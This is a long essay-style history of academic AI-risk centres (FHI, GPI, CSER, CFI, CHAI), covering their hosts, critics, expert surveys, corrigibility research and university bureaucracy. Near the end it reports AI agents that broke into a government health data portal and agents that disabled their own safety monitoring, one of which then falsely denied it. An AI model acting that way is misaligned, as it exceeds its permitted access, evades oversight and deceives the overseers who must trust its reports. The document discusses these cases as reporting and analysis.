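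Ough calls the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) less zany than FHI and "more academically legible", and its publications fit that description. The institute's *History of GPI* lists articles by its staff in *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*, and by its affiliates in *Econometrica* and the *American Economic Review*. Some of these papers criticize ideas that people at FHI had relied on. In "Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow", for example, Teruji Thomas disputes the bias that Bostrom, Sandberg and Ćirković had named.

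David Thorstad, another GPI philosopher, questioned the assumption that a higher risk of extinction makes reducing it more valuable. In the simplest case, humanity faces the same risk r in every century, and each century it survives is worth v. The expected value of the future is then v(1 - r)/r. If r is 20 percent, the future is worth four centuries on average, and removing all of this century's risk raises that to five. If r is 1 percent, the value rises from 99 to 100. The gain is one century either way, because the risks in later centuries remain. The gain is astronomical only if the risk falls to a very low level after the present danger and stays there, which is a much more specific claim. *Philosophy and Public Affairs* published Thorstad's paper, "High Risk, Low Reward", in 2023.

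Other philosophers would recognize this activity, since they often build their reputations by criticizing each other's assumptions. GPI's staff could work on AI in the same style. In 2024, Elliott Thornley published a paper in *Philosophical Studies* on how to design a machine that lets people shut it down, and presented it as a puzzle for decision theorists. CHAI's off-switch paper had addressed the same subject, so a philosophy institute could work on a technical problem about AI and still publish in journals its host paid attention to. Admittedly, AI was a far more respectable subject by 2024 than when FHI began.

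GPI also had good relations with economists. Its program for people about to start doctorates lists 14 placements, at universities including Chicago, MIT and the London School of Economics. Its second director, Vivalt, was an economist. She explains in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she was taking leave from the University of Toronto and would return in the fall to teach. An economist could therefore run an institute in the Faculty of Philosophy, which weakens Sandberg's complaint, but Oxford did not have to find her a permanent post in economics.

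GPI nevertheless closed at the end of July 2025, after seven years. Ough pointed to it as an institute that had survived the Faculty's bureaucracy, and Open Philanthropy had recommended two grants totaling £2,395,000 for its running costs. The pseudonymous barkbellowroar, in *barkbellowroar's quick takes*, credited GPI with helping to make effective altruism a legitimate academic subject and was surprised that nobody on the forum had mentioned the closure. FHI, the odder of the two, had lasted 19 years. GPI's own history gives no reason for the closure, so it is unclear whether the Faculty played any part, but a good record of journal publications was evidently not enough to make an institute permanent.

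### A host without a discipline

Huw Price held one of the best-known chairs in philosophy, but CSER did not join Cambridge's philosophy faculty. Instead, CRASSH agreed in 2013 to host it and provide what *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk* calls logistical support. This probably suited CSER better than a more ambitious arrangement. CRASSH existed to bring scholars from different fields together, so nobody there had to decide whether research on engineered viruses or thinking machines was good philosophy. CSER could take on specialists in synthetic biology and AI policy without having to fit both into one discipline.

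A host department without a discipline of its own has less to offer researchers when their contracts end. A philosopher at FHI could at least hope to impress people who might later have a philosophy post to fill. A biologist at CSER who wanted a permanent job had to impress biologists, most of whom worked elsewhere and had no particular reason to care about existential risk. CSER's staff therefore had to keep up with their own fields while trying to create a new one. The mix of fields also made it harder for outsiders to judge the center as a whole, since few people can assess work on species loss, pandemics and machine intelligence together.

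Oliver Habryka, who helped choose grants for a fund that supports work on humanity's long-term future, criticized the strategy of both CSER and CFI at length in EA Funds' *August 2019* (2019). But he thought it was good that they gave some researchers a way to work at Cambridge "with relatively little institutional oversight", which was more freedom than FHI's staff had.

### The taste for mathematics

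Computer science offered CHAI clearer standards than philosophy or the humanities, because reviewers could check a proof whatever their views on AI risk. The drawback is that researchers may choose problems because they can prove something about them. Habryka thought many technical academics had a strong incentive to use a lot of mathematics to look impressive, even when it made their writing harder to follow.

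Habryka quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint about a paper on making AI systems interruptible, which FHI's Stuart Armstrong had co-written. Yudkowsky thought the paper had to drop its caveats and add equations for show before a mainstream venue would take it, and that this made it worse than Armstrong's less formal work. Yudkowsky had little patience with peer review, so he was not a neutral judge. Neither he nor Habryka was writing about CHAI, and the criticism fits CHAI's off-switch paper poorly because its main idea is simple enough to work through in a small table.

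A more serious worry for CHAI is that computer scientists have no professional reason to ask some of the relevant questions, such as whether people ought to get what they want. Russell knew these questions mattered, but a doctoral student in his department could earn a degree more easily by improving an algorithm than by writing about justice.

### How CFI tried to combine the homes

CFI began with a competition. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, invited universities to propose new centers and asked for "bold, disruptive thinking, capable of creating a step-change in our understanding". Trinity College, Cambridge's *Pioneering intelligent futures* describes CFI as one of four centers the Trust set up in response. The Trust was an unusual funder for the subject because it had not started out believing in AI risk.

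Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh developed the winning proposal while he was running CSER. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) also credits CRASSH, and says that the new center would stand alone but work closely with CSER. Price said that such an ambitious proposal would have been impossible without CRASSH's "vision and expertise". Directors usually thank their hosts, but Trinity's account also gives CRASSH a pivotal role. The host at Cambridge therefore helped to win the money, whereas FHI's staff mostly describe the institute's host at Oxford as an obstacle to spending its funding.

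The University of Cambridge (2015) announced the ten-year, £10 million grant on 3 December. Price became director, with the machine learning professor Zoubin Ghahramani as his deputy. Bostrom led a branch at Oxford, Murray Shanahan led one at Imperial College London and Russell led one at Berkeley. Two of these five leaders were philosophers and three were AI researchers. Each already had a post in his own discipline, so CFI could bring in senior computer scientists without asking a philosophy faculty to appoint them, which FHI had never managed to do on its own.

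Oxford's work on AI risk was done through FHI and the Martin School. The Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) calls the School FHI's parent organization and does not mention the Faculty of Philosophy. This may only reflect a press officer's choice. Bostrom expected the money to let FHI expand its research, while Ian Goldin took the chance to point out that the School had supported the subject early.

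Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that finding an executive director was the first priority and that research posts would likely start in April 2017. The postdocs were to work in several disciplines and at all four universities. The founders divided the money, and Russell's share was roughly a tenth of the total, so he still needed money from Open Philanthropy to set up CHAI. CFI linked the branches, but each still depended on its own university for most of what a center needs.

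### A wider remit and a neutral name

Anyone who joined the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) had to be ready to explain its name to colleagues. The name "Centre for the Future of Intelligence" (CFI) doesn't imply that AI is dangerous, or even that it will ever match human beings. CFI's founders planned to study autonomous weapons, different kinds of intelligence and the responsible development of technology, as well as the prospect of machines more capable than people. Ó hÉigeartaigh said the aim was to place CSER's concerns about advanced AI "in a broader context".

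This made it easier for AI researchers to take part. In the announcement, Ghahramani describes machines that recognize images, translate languages and drive cars, and says he hopes that research "continues to benefit humanity", which implies that it already did. A machine learning researcher could agree with all of this without accepting that the field might end in disaster.

The founders presented the center somewhat differently to different readers. On the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, Ó hÉigeartaigh said that CFI would have the long-term safety of AI "at its core" but a broader remit than CSER's focus on catastrophic AI risk and superintelligence. The university's announcement referred to opportunities and challenges, "both short and long term". The two descriptions are compatible, and each would have appealed to its readers. The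 university also openly discussed machines that might become much more intelligent than humans, and quoted Stephen Hawking's view that this could be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity.

A wider remit also helped because people who worried about AI were quarreling over which problems to worry about. Baum (2016) reported that many AI researchers disliked the attention superintelligence was getting, and quoted Kate Crawford of Microsoft, who called it a distraction from AI's "very real problems" today. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2018) called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists". CFI could employ both, whereas a center devoted only to superintelligence would probably have started with the presentists as opponents.

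The remit's effect on the Leverhulme Trust's decision is harder to establish. The broader plan did do better than CSER's earlier proposals on existential risk, which two public funders had turned down. But it also went to a different funder, one that had asked for bold ideas, in a year when AI was constantly in the news and thousands of people had signed Russell's letter.

### The fear of dilution

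Some people who cared most about catastrophe thought that CFI had compromised too much to gain acceptance. They often criticized an argument made by Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, the executive directors of CFI and CSER. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), the two argued that it was a mistake to treat the immediate and distant problems of AI as separate, partly because decisions made now can shape later technology. For example, if governments agree early on that only a human may decide to kill, developers may put more effort into AI that assists people and less into AI that replaces them.

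Habryka objected that the article counted widespread job losses as a long-term concern, alongside the danger of AI beyond human control. He thought these problems were completely different in scale, and that nothing in the article represented what really worried Bostrom. He compared the two kinds of research to physics and architecture, which deal with many of the same objects but need different ways of thinking. He also feared that linking extinction risk to disputes about unemployment would make it a partisan issue. He saw the article as diplomacy between two camps and thought it might do more harm than good.

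He admitted that one article did not prove his case against the two centers, though he thought it was typical of their work. The same round of grants included $75,080 for Jess Whittlestone to spend a year at CFI studying the links between short-term and long-term AI policy. According to Habryka, the fund's other members mainly trusted her judgment and were more hesitant about CFI.

Her application contains a good reply to him. She pointed out that automated surveillance, which already existed, could help entrench an authoritarian government. If such a government became permanent, that could be an existential catastrophe even though the technology is ordinary. Prunkl and Whittlestone later argued in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that people use the two labels inconsistently and that the labels do not capture what researchers disagree about. "Long-term" can describe a technology that is decades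 away, or the lasting effects of one in use today.

Habryka's objection is still reasonable as a point about money and attention. CFI paid for research on both privacy and the control of superintelligent machines, and a postdoc who studies the first is not studying the second. Work on extreme outcomes continued, including in AI: Futures and Responsibility, a joint program of CFI and CSER that studies how AI might have "long-lasting or extreme impacts on society" and what people can do about them. But this was now one program among several, and without a breakdown of how CFI spent its £10 million, it is hard to say how much money and attention research on catastrophic risks lost.

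### Department or director?

Philosophy was probably the best home for long-term AI risk while the subject was mainly questions. Computer science became better for the parts that Russell and his students had turned into well-defined problems. CRASSH suited a center that covered many dangers and had famous founders to speak for it. CFI's structure helped get established people to work under one name but made the center's purpose less definite.

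It is much harder to say whether the hosts caused the centers' successes and troubles. Bostrom is a philosopher and Russell is a computer scientist, and each put his center in his own discipline. FHI's record therefore reflects both philosophy as a host and Bostrom as a director, and there is no obvious way to separate the two influences. Price went outside his own discipline, but he took both of his centers to the same host, CRASSH.

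FHI and GPI make the best available comparison because they shared a faculty, a main donor and eventually a building. GPI got along better with the Faculty, which suggests that the Faculty could accept an institute that studied the far future. Some of FHI's own people put much of the blame on its management. Cotton-Barratt, who resigned in 2021, wrote that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the university. But GPI also differed from FHI in its research. It worked mainly in philosophy and economics and published in the journals that academics in those fields respect, so the Faculty presumably had to make far fewer allowances for it.

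FHI's history also makes it unlikely that either the department or the director was the whole explanation. Bostrom ran FHI in the same Faculty for 19 years, and the arrangement was tolerable for roughly the first decade. Over time the institute grew, received money with fewer conditions and employed more people from other fields. Several of its staff told Ough that relations worsened when the Faculty got a new chair in 2018. By late 2020 FHI was under a hiring freeze. But GPI also began in 2018, so the new chair alone cannot explain why FHI fared worse than GPI.

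Both institutes that closed belonged to philosophy at Oxford, but two cases at one university cannot show whether the problem was philosophy, Oxford or neither. The host's influence on the research is easier to see. Sandberg recalls that in the early years FHI's researchers sometimes had to work on less relevant topics, partly to pay the bills and partly to fit in with the academics around them. At Berkeley, researchers who wanted to make machines safe were soon proving theorems.

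## How philosophers and AI researchers received the centers

Few people outside the field would hear about a theorem on an off switch, so many academics probably first learned of the centers from the news. Some mocked the subject and some argued against it in print, but many more seem to have taken no interest. The mockery and the arguments are not always easy to tell apart, because a critic could make a serious argument with a joke.

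### Terminator studies

When Cambridge announced CSER in November 2012, the BBC illustrated its article, *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied*, with a picture from the *Terminator* films, in which machines turn on their makers. The article fairly reported Price's worry about "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us". Anyone who saw only the headline and picture would have thought he feared malicious machines.

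Readers of the forum LessWrong collected 16 of the launch stories in *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012), and one reader counted the film references. Eight stories had a *Terminator* picture and 11 mentioned the films in the text. Only New Scientist avoided both the pictures and any mention of Arnold Schwarzenegger or HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Rees wrote a sober article for the Guardian, mostly about other risks, but the paper put the Terminator in the header. Higher Ed Dive, a trade publication for universities, also repeated the joke "Terminator studies".

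The founders had wanted the attention. Ó hÉigeartaigh, then FHI's project manager, told the forum that CSER had run a "deliberate and well-orchestrated 'media splash' campaign". He also pointed out that the center had published nothing because it had no employees yet. A skeptical academic would therefore have found famous names and a website, but no research to judge.

FHI had a similar problem for longer. Sandberg recalls that the institute often worried about too much media exposure, which took up time and could set off "cascades of misunderstanding". One tabloid ran a headline beginning "WAKE UP LAZY 'BOTS!" about robotic aliens hibernating before a dramatic return. It presumably referred to a paper by Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković on why, given the physics of information processing, an advanced civilization might choose to wait. Sandberg finds the headlines amusing, and some of his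 colleagues enjoyed publicity, but he says many of FHI's topics once drew "sneers of derision".

It is hard to measure how much this hurt the centers among academics. The best evidence is that serious critics often attacked a claim the centers had not made. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), complains that the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the philosopher John Searle had answered a Hollywood story about evil robots. The press was not solely to blame, since Searle had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and was reviewing it.

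In 2016 Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who ran the Allen Institute for AI, published an article that quoted an anonymous senior researcher comparing Bostrom to Donald Trump. Etzioni later agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work and apologized to Bostrom, who accepted.

### Too far away to study

The best-known dismissal came from Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and was then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Ng accepted that evil AI might be a problem in hundreds or thousands of years, but he did not know how anyone could work on it productively now.

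Fortune (2016) reported that he did not mind if others set up committees to study the question, as long as he did not have to sit on one. That attitude was not a problem for a new center, which needed some researchers to join and the rest to leave it alone.

Brooks was more hostile. He had directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he called worry about intentionally evil AI "pure fear mongering" and thought it was a mistake to expect such AI in the next few hundred years. He gave the Roomba as an example. It circles for as long as it detects the sound of dirt hitting its suction system, but it cannot tell a person from a chair and has no concept of a house. A machine that wanted to harm people would need a deep understanding of them, and Brooks thought that recent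 successes in image recognition had done little to bring that closer. He added that people had built winged aircraft for over a century before anyone made one that could land on a branch like a bird.

Brooks approvingly quoted Michael Jordan, a leading machine learning researcher and Russell's colleague at Berkeley, as saying that people were decades or centuries from understanding the deep principles of the brain. Jordan was talking about neuroscience and inflated claims for big data, two years before CHAI existed, so the quotation is weak evidence of his opinion of the center. Published objections to CSER from named colleagues at Cambridge are harder to find, perhaps because they approved of it or didn't care enough to write.

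In a 2017 interview, reposted that year as *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again*, Brooks said that those who called AI an existential threat, such as Hawking and Rees, did not work in AI. This was true of Hawking and Rees, but Russell did work in AI.

Supporters of the research replied that the date mattered less than Ng and Brooks assumed. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) argued that research should start anyway because making human-level AI safe would take several decades, though both writers expected such AI later than AI scientists tended to. MIRI similarly argued that powerful AI being 200 years away would be no comfort if safe AI were 250 years away.

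Brooks was also too confident about the date. He cited a study in which Stuart Armstrong, who was at FHI, and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions about human-level AI. Experts had done no better than amateurs, and the predicted dates clustered 15 to 25 years after the predictions were made. Brooks concluded that nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, but then told his readers to relax because it would most likely take centuries. Sotala pointed out in a comment that this uncertainty also meant nobody should be sure it was far away. Sotala was right, though Brooks's examples were decent evidence that progress in robotics is slow.

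None of this answers Ng's doubt about whether useful work was possible. The best answer was an example of such work, like the 2016 off-switch paper, although nobody could say how well its results would apply to the machines people eventually built.

### Whether a machine can want anything

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at the Oxford Internet Institute, thought the whole argument rested on a confusion about intelligence. He worked at the same university as FHI but in a different department. In his newspaper column *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, he argued that a computer has no understanding, consciousness or intuitions, and so lacks even the intelligence of a mouse. He agreed with Hawking's warning that full AI could end the human race, but said the same was true of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse.

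Luciano Floridi's essay *Should we be afraid of AI?* calls true AI "utterly implausible". It divides the debate into two churches, the Singularitarians, who expect an explosion of machine intelligence, and the "AItheists", who deny that true AI is possible. It criticizes both. He published an academic version, *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, in a newsletter of the American Philosophical Association. A later piece, *Ultraintelligent Machines*, responds to people who say that AI is improving slowly but steadily. He writes that today's machines have the intelligence of an abacus, which is zero, and that adding zeros still gives zero.

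Searle, who taught philosophy at Berkeley, made a related argument that a machine can't be malicious without real motives, and can't have motives without consciousness. He thought a person could program robots to kill, but superintelligent computers would never set out to destroy humanity on their own. Etzioni also objected to the idea of machines with their own goals, but for a different reason. In a 2014 essay, reposted as The Dragon's Tales' *Time to Talk Intelligently About AI* (2014), he said the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy", even though a clever system doesn't automatically acquire a will of its own.

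In a reply to Brooks and others that MIRI quotes, Russell accepts most of this but denies that it matters. His concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". If a machine's objective depends on only some of the things it can change, it will often set the rest to extreme values. Suppose a machine divides 100 units of electricity between a factory and a hospital, and its objective includes only the factory's output. The best plan under that objective gives the factory all 100 units. The machine would choose this plan without any malice towards patients or any goal of its own, and a better planner would only find the same plan faster.

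The argument seems to me to depend on this point, and Russell seems to have the stronger case. Floridi's sum comes to zero only if a machine must understand the world to act effectively in it. Chess programs had already beaten the best players without understanding anything in Floridi's sense. Floridi could still reply that chess is narrow and that general competence needs real understanding, but that is a prediction about technology, and a definition of intelligence cannot settle it.

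The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in Prospect, raised a different objection, that the disaster stories needed people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI and foolish enough to give it control without testing it. Russell's argument doesn't fully answer this, because careful engineers might notice the hospital going dark in a trial run.

The Next Web (2016) ridiculed Floridi in return, suggesting that "Mickey Mouse philosophers" like him might be the real problem. Micaela Simeone's *Unknown Future, Repeated Present* (2022) compared Floridi and Bostrom as storytellers and argued that each man's choice of narrative carried hidden assumptions about what deserves attention.

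### The harms already here

Ng and Floridi both thought that talk of superintelligence distracted from more urgent problems. Ng told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that hype about evil AI was covering up a much more serious issue, the loss of jobs. Later critics also named discrimination, privacy and labor rights as more urgent problems.

FHI's own record complicates Ng's argument, because money for studying distant AI also helped to make job losses more prominent. The Martin School technology program that paid for much of FHI's work from 2011 also employed Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who devised a new way to estimate which occupations machines might take over. Their estimate that 47 percent of jobs might be at risk became one of the most cited claims about automation, although Sandberg says that many people misunderstood it.

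One program doesn't show what happened to public attention overall. Newspapers have limited space, and a story about extinction may well displace one about a biased hiring system. The critics who said this happened and the centers that denied it did little to measure it. CFI had already tried to avoid the dispute by studying both kinds of problem.

Etzioni similarly complained that gloomy predictions ignore AI's benefits, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Russell and Allan Dafoe, who was then at Yale and later joined FHI, called the argument nonsense and repeated Russell's comparison with nuclear safety engineers.

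### What the surveys could show

That exchange came from a dispute over what AI researchers believed. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had cited surveys he ran in 2012 and 2013 with Vincent Müller, another philosopher on FHI's team. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, their paper on the surveys, asked when there would be a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Etzioni distrusted the result and ran his own poll. He wrote to 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a title given to senior researchers as an honor, and asked only when superintelligence would arrive.

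According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows replied. None expected superintelligent AI within the next 10 years, 7.5 percent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent in more than 25 years, and 25 percent never. Etzioni treated anything over 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that the experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat.

Dafoe and Russell replied to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Etzioni had not asked his respondents whether superintelligence was a threat. He had counted Russell among the unworried because Russell had ticked "more than 25 years". Dafoe and Russell pointed out that the same figures would support the headline that 75 percent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. Müller and Bostrom, by contrast, had asked whether the effect on humanity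 would be good or bad. More than half of the most-cited researchers who responded to them gave at least a 15 percent chance that it would be bad or catastrophic.

Dafoe and Russell were right about Etzioni's question. Their own figure of "more than half" was weaker than it sounds, because only 29 of the 100 most-cited researchers had answered, so it could mean just 15 people. Etzioni's response rate was higher, but 113 of the fellows he contacted did not answer. Of those who did, 74 chose "more than 25 years" or "never". The true share among all the fellows he contacted could be anywhere from 38 percent, if all the nonrespondents disagreed with those 74, to 97 percent, if they all agreed.

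The AI Impacts project, which grew out of work at FHI, then ran a much larger survey. Katja Grace and colleagues, including Dafoe and FHI's Owain Evans, wrote to people who had published at two large machine learning conferences. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports the results. They repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023.

| Survey | Replies | Event | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
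| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013, all groups | 170 of 549 | Machines do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| The same survey, most-cited researchers only | 29 of 100 | As above | 2050 |
| Etzioni, 2016 | 80 of 193 | Superintelligence | Not asked |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 of 1,634 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| Grace's second round, 2022 | 738 of about 4,300 | As above | 2060 |
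| Grace's third round, 2023 | 2,778 of about 20,000 | As above | 2047 |

Survey results depended heavily on who was asked. About two-thirds of Müller and Bostrom's replies came from people at conferences on general AI or the philosophy of AI, who were presumably more likely than most to take the idea seriously. Slate Star Codex praised Grace's survey for avoiding this bias and coming closer to mainstream opinion.

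Wording mattered even more. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The even-chance date was 2061 for tasks and 2138 for occupations. This 77-year gap suggests that most respondents had no settled view. The researchers asked only for current best guesses, in a questionnaire that they said typically took 12 minutes (reproduced in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*).

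Questions about danger had the same problem. In 2023, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on which version of the question they saw. Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president whom the survey team contacted, argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking about extinction at all promotes the idea that AI threatens it. If people who agree with him tend not to answer the survey, the results overstate concern. About 14 percent of those contacted responded, so this bias can't be ruled out.

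People connected with FHI produced most of this evidence, which is another reason for caution, although Etzioni, a skeptic, asked a worse question in his own poll. Sandberg himself concludes only that there was little consensus and good reason to doubt the forecasts. Still, the surveys show that by 2016 a substantial minority of ordinary machine learning researchers, when asked, gave disaster a non-negligible probability, which refuted the claim that only outsiders worried. David McAllester, an AAAI fellow and machine learning researcher in Chicago, had already said publicly that he thought fully automated intelligent machines would inevitably learn to design better versions of themselves.

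Recent opinion is still divided. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports on a panel polled that April and May about when AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) said 2047. This milestone excludes physical work, so it should be easier to reach than the one in Grace's surveys, but the dates are no earlier than her 2023 result.

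### Making a science of it

FHI responded to AI researchers who doubted that safety was a science by publishing at their conferences. In 2015 Armstrong and three co-authors from outside Oxford presented a paper on "corrigibility", meaning that a system lets people correct it, at a workshop of the AAAI's annual conference. Workshops are fairly easy to get into, but the following year he and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind published "Safely Interruptible Agents" at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, which has stricter reviewing.

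Orseau and Armstrong gave the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or get a larger reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it in. Because these interruptions reduce the reward from going out, a robot that learns from its rewards may come to stay indoors even on dry days. Orseau and Armstrong formally defined a system that doesn't learn from interruptions in this way. They proved that one common learning method already meets the definition and that another needs only a small change.

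FHI's staff also attended the Future of Life Institute's conferences in Puerto Rico in 2015 and Asilomar in 2017, where they met leading AI researchers. Sandberg credits all this with helping to make technical safety a credible field. He has an interest in thinking so, and Russell's work at Berkeley surely helped at least as much. But the influence of Jan Leike, a former FHI researcher, is hard to dispute. He later helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a system's answers and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. According to Ough, every major language model now depends on it. AI companies adopted the method because it improved their products, regardless of their views on Bostrom.

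### What philosophers thought of FHI

Philosophers outside Oxford were willing to discuss superintelligence as an ordinary academic topic. David Chalmers, one of the best-known philosophers of mind and later a CSER adviser, published a long article on it that drew 26 commentaries. His reply to them, *The Singularity*, reads like any other exchange in the field. The commentators disagreed with him on many points but evidently thought the subject worth discussing.

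The evidence from inside Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy is thinner and less favorable. One source is the unnamed academic who told Ough that the philosophers had little regard for FHI. Another, a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism who is also unnamed, said that the university and the Faculty had rarely shown much interest or pride in effective altruism, and suspected personal grudges. Both remarks are secondhand, and the second comes from an interested party. Neither includes an argument against any of FHI's papers. If the remarks are accurate, indifference was probably more common in the Faculty than reasoned rejection.

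More people spoke up when the institute closed in April 2024. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, commenting on an announcement of Sandberg's history, said he was shocked that the Faculty had frozen FHI's fundraising and wrote of "extraordinary institutional hostility". But he was writing on a forum for effective altruists, and he was objecting to FHI's treatment more than defending its research. He also criticized FHI's short contracts for keeping out mid-career academics, who were unlikely to give up a permanent job for a temporary one. He disliked Sandberg's suggestion that such people were careerists.

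Fin Moorhouse, a former FHI scholar, listed 14 ideas that he thought FHI deserved significant credit for. One of them, the "unilateralist's curse," could be useful to a philosopher with no interest in AI. It arises when any one of several well-meaning people can take a step that affects everybody, such as publishing dangerous information. Suppose the step is harmful and each of ten people has a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking it good. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 - 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Bostrom, Sandberg and Thomas Douglas published the argument in *Social Epistemology* in 2016.

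In another tribute, Haggstrom (2024), who calls Sandberg a friend, hoped that the institute's ideas would live on and help create a splendid future. *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), published on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, was more reserved. It noted that nobody had made the Faculty's reasons public, and listed dissatisfaction with FHI's research as only one of several possibilities.

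Some philosophers rejected the ideas themselves. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, attacks the view that protecting humanity's long-term future should take priority, and links many of its champions to FHI. The essay challenged the values behind the institute's purpose. By then, longtermism was prominent enough to draw such criticism, as Bostrom's ideas had not been in 2005.

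### What no longer sounds speculative

Several of the old objections now look weak. Brooks thought that people would be spectacularly lucky to have AI with the intentionality of a lizard by 2044. By late 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, often finished software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. They may still understand nothing in Floridi's sense, but they act effectively.

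Their developers have also reported small-scale cases in which agents acted outside their control. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) describes an OpenAI agent that broke into a government health data portal. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) covers two agents that treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, one of which then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. Pinker had doubted that clever engineers would give a machine so much freedom before understanding how it would behave.

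These incidents were far from catastrophic, and the prime minister of Australia called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor. People still disagree about whether a far more capable system could permanently escape human control. But researchers can now study why machines work around their overseers by examining real cases, which makes Ng's complaint that nobody could work on the problem productively much weaker.

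## How university administrators dealt with the centers

The university employed FHI's researchers, so the Faculty's administrators had to pay them, account for their spending, and handle FHI's invoices, grants and requests to hire. They could not ignore FHI the way philosophers who thought little of it could ignore its papers. The administrators' routine work seems to have mattered more to FHI's survival than anything its critics wrote.

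### What administrators control

The examples below come mostly from Ough and Sandberg, and nearly all of them originate with people who worked at FHI.

| Area | What FHI needed from administrators | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | An account from which it could spend the money | One small grant took 308 emails |
| Recruitment | Approval of the post, the pay and the contract | Slow procedures cost FHI a new hire, according to a former member of Bostrom's team |
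| Purchases | Payment of bills | FHI bought a guest a SIM card and did not cancel it, so the Faculty kept paying the monthly charge |
| Travel | Permission and insurance | Staff traveled without risk assessments, and the university reproved them |
| Computing | Email and a website | Staff used Gmail instead of Outlook, which brought another reproof; from 2022 FHI could not update its own site |
| Outside work | Permission to hold a second job | The university would not let Allan Dafoe also work for DeepMind |

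Most of these rules have an obvious purpose. An employer is responsible for its staff when they travel, and a university has to be able to show donors how it spent their money. FHI's offenses were minor, but each made extra work for an administrator, who would then have had less reason to do the institute a favor.

Growth made FHI harder to administer. By the eve of the pandemic, it had grown from a handful of researchers to about 40 staff, plus interns, summer fellows and visitors. Short contracts added to the work. If 40 people have contracts averaging two and a half years, about 16 contracts end every year, and each one needs an extension or a new search. If the same 40 people held permanent posts for 30 years each, only one or two would leave in a typical year. A single donation can fund dozens of researchers, but the Faculty's office doesn't grow with them unless somebody plans for it.

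FHI's own management also did not keep up with its growth. Sandberg writes that an organization cannot keep an informal structure past a certain size, and that FHI "somewhat failed" to replace its informal structure gracefully.

### One grant and 308 emails

Carrick Flynn handled the grant that prompted the joke about "the Oxford". He had a law degree from Yale and had started at FHI by volunteering for the lowest-level office tasks. In a comment on the online announcement of Sandberg's history, he confirmed that the figure of 308 emails was not exaggerated. All of them came after the funder and the university had approved the grant.

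At five minutes each, the emails would have taken about 26 hours, or more than three working days. That is a lot of time for a small grant, though it would matter little for one of several million pounds. Neither Flynn nor Sandberg explains what the emails were about, so it is unclear whether the Faculty's procedures, the central university's procedures or FHI's own paperwork caused the trouble. University staff presumably had to read or write most of the emails too, and may have found the process just as frustrating.

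Early in the pandemic, Jan Kulveit led a project at FHI that forecast the spread of COVID-19. He wanted to extend it to the whole world and warn governments about a second wave, and a philanthropic funder offered to pay. According to Ough, the university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because the money would have gone to software engineers outside Oxford. The expansion never happened. Kulveit thought academia processed grants too slowly for a crisis, and he worried that the same would be true of other risks FHI studied.

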